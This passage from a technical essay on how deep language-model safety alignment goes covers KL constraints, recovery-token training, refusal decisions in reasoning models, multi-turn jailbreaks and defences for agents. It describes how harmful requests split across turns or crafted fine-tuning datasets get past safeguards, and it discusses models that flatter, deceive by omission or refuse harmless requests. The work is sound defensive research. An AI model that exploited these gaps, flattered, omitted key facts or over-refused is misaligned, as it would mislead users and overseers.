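Young derives a training objective that would produce this kind of depth. Under the usual objective, the reward gives no reason to change tokens that come after the outcome is certain. Young adds a term that does:

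λ · E[ harm(y) ] + μ · E_Q[ Σ_t γ^{t−1} · (1 − P_t) ] + KL( π ‖ π_base )

Q is a distribution of harmful prefixes, and P_t is the probability that the next token is a "recovery token" such as "Sorry". The coefficient μ sets the penalty's strength, and γ, which is at most one, reduces the penalty with depth.

After a prefix that has already determined the harm, the best policy shifts the log-odds of a recovery token by a fixed amount, b = μγ^{t−1}. If the base model's probability is p₀ and the new one is p, then

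ln( p/(1 − p) ) = ln( p₀/(1 − p₀) ) + b

KL cost = b · p − ln( 1 − p₀ + p₀ · e^b )

Suppose the base model would recover at the next token 1% of the time.

| Shift in log-odds, b | Chance of a recovery token | KL cost at that position, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 0.08 |
| 4 | 36% | 0.99 |
| 6 | 80% | 3.2 |
| 8 | 97% | 4.3 |

With μ = 8 and γ = 0.98, the chance is 68% after 20 harmful tokens, 16% after 50 and 3% after 100. Setting γ to 1 keeps it at 97% throughout, but the summed cost grows without limit as responses get longer. A small shift can still help over many tokens. At 7% per token, the model has an 88% chance of producing a recovery token within 30 tokens, though it may have written something harmful by then.

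These formulas give the recovery penalty and the KL equal weight after each prefix, but in the objective the penalty averages over the supplied prefixes in Q, while the KL averages over text that the model writes. If the model writes a given harmful opening once in 1,000 responses, a change that adds 4.3 nats of KL after that opening adds only about 0.004 nats to the sequence KL. Deeper protection can therefore require much less KL than Young's formula implies, at least if the network can change its behaviour after harmful prefixes without changing it elsewhere.

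Young's paper contains no experiments. Young also acknowledges that refusing halfway through is sometimes worse than finishing the response with more context. Young gives "I" as an example of a recovery token, but "I" can also begin a sentence that continues the harmful answer.

### Which model to stay close to

A model that recovers must differ substantially from its base model in how it continues harmful text. Qi and colleagues measured a much higher KL divergence at late positions of harmful answers after recovery training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar change from a different training method. At positions 20 to 100 of unsafe responses, the average gap between the unaligned and aligned models' log-probabilities for the actual token rose from 3.3 to 9.0. If those responses were typical of the unaligned model, that gap would equal the forward KL per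 token. By comparison, Ziegler and colleagues' reverse KL target for positive continuations averaged about 0.4 nats per token.

A constraint can therefore either preserve depth or prevent it. Suppose a developer limits the KL over continuations of the five-token harmful openings to an average of 0.05 nats. The data-processing inequality then gives the possible rates of harmful responses:

| Reference model | Its own rate of harmful responses | Possible rates under the limit |
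|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-2-7B-Chat | 42.1% | 27% to 58% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat after recovery training | 2.8% | 0% to 9% |

With the original model as the reference, no amount of recovery training could get the rate below 27%. It would make more sense to do the recovery training first, without this limit, and then use the resulting model as the reference for later fine-tuning.

The conflict matters most when a method measures divergence on harmful text, as an SFT penalty does if the training data contains harmful answers. The model's own responses rarely begin with harmful text, so a penalty computed on those responses has little effect on the model's ability to recover from a harmful opening.

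The reference can also be safer than the model being trained. Fu and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues in *EOPSA*, train a model to match a frozen copy of itself that is given an added safety instruction. The KL term then moves the model toward the new behaviour instead of limiting how far it changes.

How well this works depends on the instruction. Fu and colleagues measured how often each candidate instruction turned the copy's unsafe responses into safe ones. Across three instructions with rates from 9% to 78%, higher rates went with less harmful behaviour after training in all three models tested.

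### Where reasoning models decide

A reasoning model's response may begin with hundreds of tokens of reasoning before the answer starts. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 differ on which part of this reasoning determines whether the model refuses.

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) generated five chains of thought for each of 2,446 prompts and five answers from each chain. They scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance), then compared the standard deviation of the scores across all answers to a prompt with that across answers from the same chain.

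| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers from one chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this drop would occur even if the reasoning had no effect, because small samples tend to understate the spread. For an outcome that happens 4% of the time, the standard deviation averages 0.15 in samples of 25 but only 0.075 in samples of five. The drop for GPT-OSS-20B is too large for sample size to explain. For some prompts in several models, some chains always led to compliance and others never did, which is stronger evidence that the reasoning matters.

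Yamaguchi and colleagues then took 32 such prompts for each of two models and regenerated the response from successive points in the reasoning. In the distilled Llama model, which was trained to imitate another model's reasoning, the first sentence often determined the outcome. For one prompt, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In GPT-OSS-20B, which had explicit safety training, the outcome became certain more gradually.

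Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found an even earlier signal by training a linear classifier on four models' internal states at the first token of reasoning. The classifier had a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88% in predicting whether the final answer would be a refusal. The first token's text alone predicted almost nothing. After the first 20% of the reasoning, answers sampled from the same prefix nearly always agreed. Switching reasoning on changed the majority outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and it did not reduce both harmful compliance and needless refusals in any model.

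These results are compatible because most prompts are clear enough for a model to treat them the same way every time, and Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately selected the exceptions for their sentence-by-sentence test. But limiting divergence on the first five tokens would not necessarily protect a decision made early. A decision made in the first fifth of a 1,000-token chain of thought could come as late as token 200. And if the first token's text carries almost no information about the outcome, a model can keep the reference's probabilities for that token while its internal tendency to refuse changes.

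The decisive change can also come at the end of the reasoning. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a similar classifier to follow the predicted chance of refusal through the chain of thought. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance stayed high until the last few tokens before the answer, where it dropped sharply. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop.

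Yin and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the 700 safety examples with the largest drops, out of about 40,000. Attack success on JailbreakBench fell from 32.0% to 5.0% for one model and from 31.2% to 3.0% for the other, close to the 2.5% and 1.0% achieved with the full dataset. A schedule that counts positions from the first token of reasoning would miss these final tokens, because chains of thought vary in length. Counting from the start of the answer would make more sense for such models.

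Protecting only the reasoning or only the answer may not be enough. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) reports that an intervention on one model's internal activations reversed 39% of refusals when the researchers kept the chain of thought fixed and 70% when they removed it. Refusal in that model therefore depended on both its written reasoning and its internal state.

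### Conversations and agents

In a conversation with many turns, a harmful request can be spread over messages that each look innocent. The model may then never reach a point where the reference would have opened with a refusal. Ma and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five sets of such conversations, and it responded safely 59.9% of the time on average, but only 38.0% of the time on attacks written by people. A constraint that perfectly preserved this model's behaviour would also preserve its unsafe responses.

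Training the model to state an explicit decision before each reply, with a program checking the final decision, raised these figures to 90.4% and 58.5%. Instructions without training raised the average only to 66.3%. The trained model also refused more harmless requests, with refusals rising from 10.0% to 20.4% on one test and from 30.0% to 54.4% on another. In a version with a reward model, removing the decision line while keeping the assessment made the model less safe against human-written attacks than it had been before training. An early control point can therefore be very useful, but this model had to be trained to have one.

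Small risks also accumulate over long agent tasks, in which a model takes actions such as editing files or sending messages, so a limit that looks strict for one response can be very loose for a whole task. Suppose a model takes a harmful action on 1.5% of turns, and a limit of 0.05 nats on the deciding token lets this rise to 6.7%. If turns are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in 50 turns rises from 53% to 97%.

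The token that determines whether an action is harmful may also come late in each turn. A command to delete a file begins the same way whether the file is temporary or the user's only copy; only the file name differs. The constrained SFT experiments of Qi and colleagues used single requests, so they provide no evidence about multi-turn tasks.

### Faults without an opening phrase

Flattery and deception have no standard opening comparable to the "I cannot" of a refusal. If a user asks whether a flawed proof is correct, an honest response and a flattering one can both begin by thanking the user and summarising the argument, then differ only when they reach the faulty step. Extra weight on the first five tokens would help preserve the opening but give no extra protection to the assessment of that step.

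Deception by omission is even harder to guard against, because there may be no single token at which the response becomes misleading. A summary that leaves out a serious side effect can contain only true sentences. Fine-tuning may slightly lower the probability of mentioning the side effect at each point where it could have come up.

A limit on the sequence KL applies to such a response as a whole, so the developer doesn't have to find the decisive token. Uniform KL penalties have also worked against emergent misalignment, which has no fixed opening either. But keeping a model close to the reference model also preserves the reference model's tendency to flatter, and the limit may have to be very tight to prevent a modest increase in flattery.

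### One layer among several

A limit on the opening tokens still has value. Qi and colleagues propose constrained SFT as an additional layer of defence for fine-tuning services. It takes little extra compute, and it prevented most of the harm in their main test. Fu and colleagues measured an early spike in divergence in reasoning models, which suggests that the opening can matter there too.

How much protection the constraint adds depends on whether it stops the harmful datasets that other defences miss. If a data filter misses 10% of harmful datasets, the constraint fails on 5%, and these failures are independent, then 0.5% get past both. The failures may well be independent when an unskilled customer uploads harmful data. But if someone designs a dataset to defeat both defences, the failures coincide and the constraint adds little.

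Other defenses can cover later positions. Lyu and colleagues argue for training models to recover from harmful text anywhere in a response, and their first version of this training made models more robust to harmful passages in the middle of a refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes a way to check a response while the model is writing it. The method inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn and reads the model's internal state at those tokens. That state separates harmful from harmless text much more clearly than the state at ordinary tokens.

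A safeguard that is easy to add can still do harm if it makes a model look safer than it is. A fine-tuned model that opens with the usual refusals will pass a test that checks only the start of each response. Young recommends measuring the chance that a model recovers after harmful prefixes of several lengths, which would show whether any protection remains beyond the opening.
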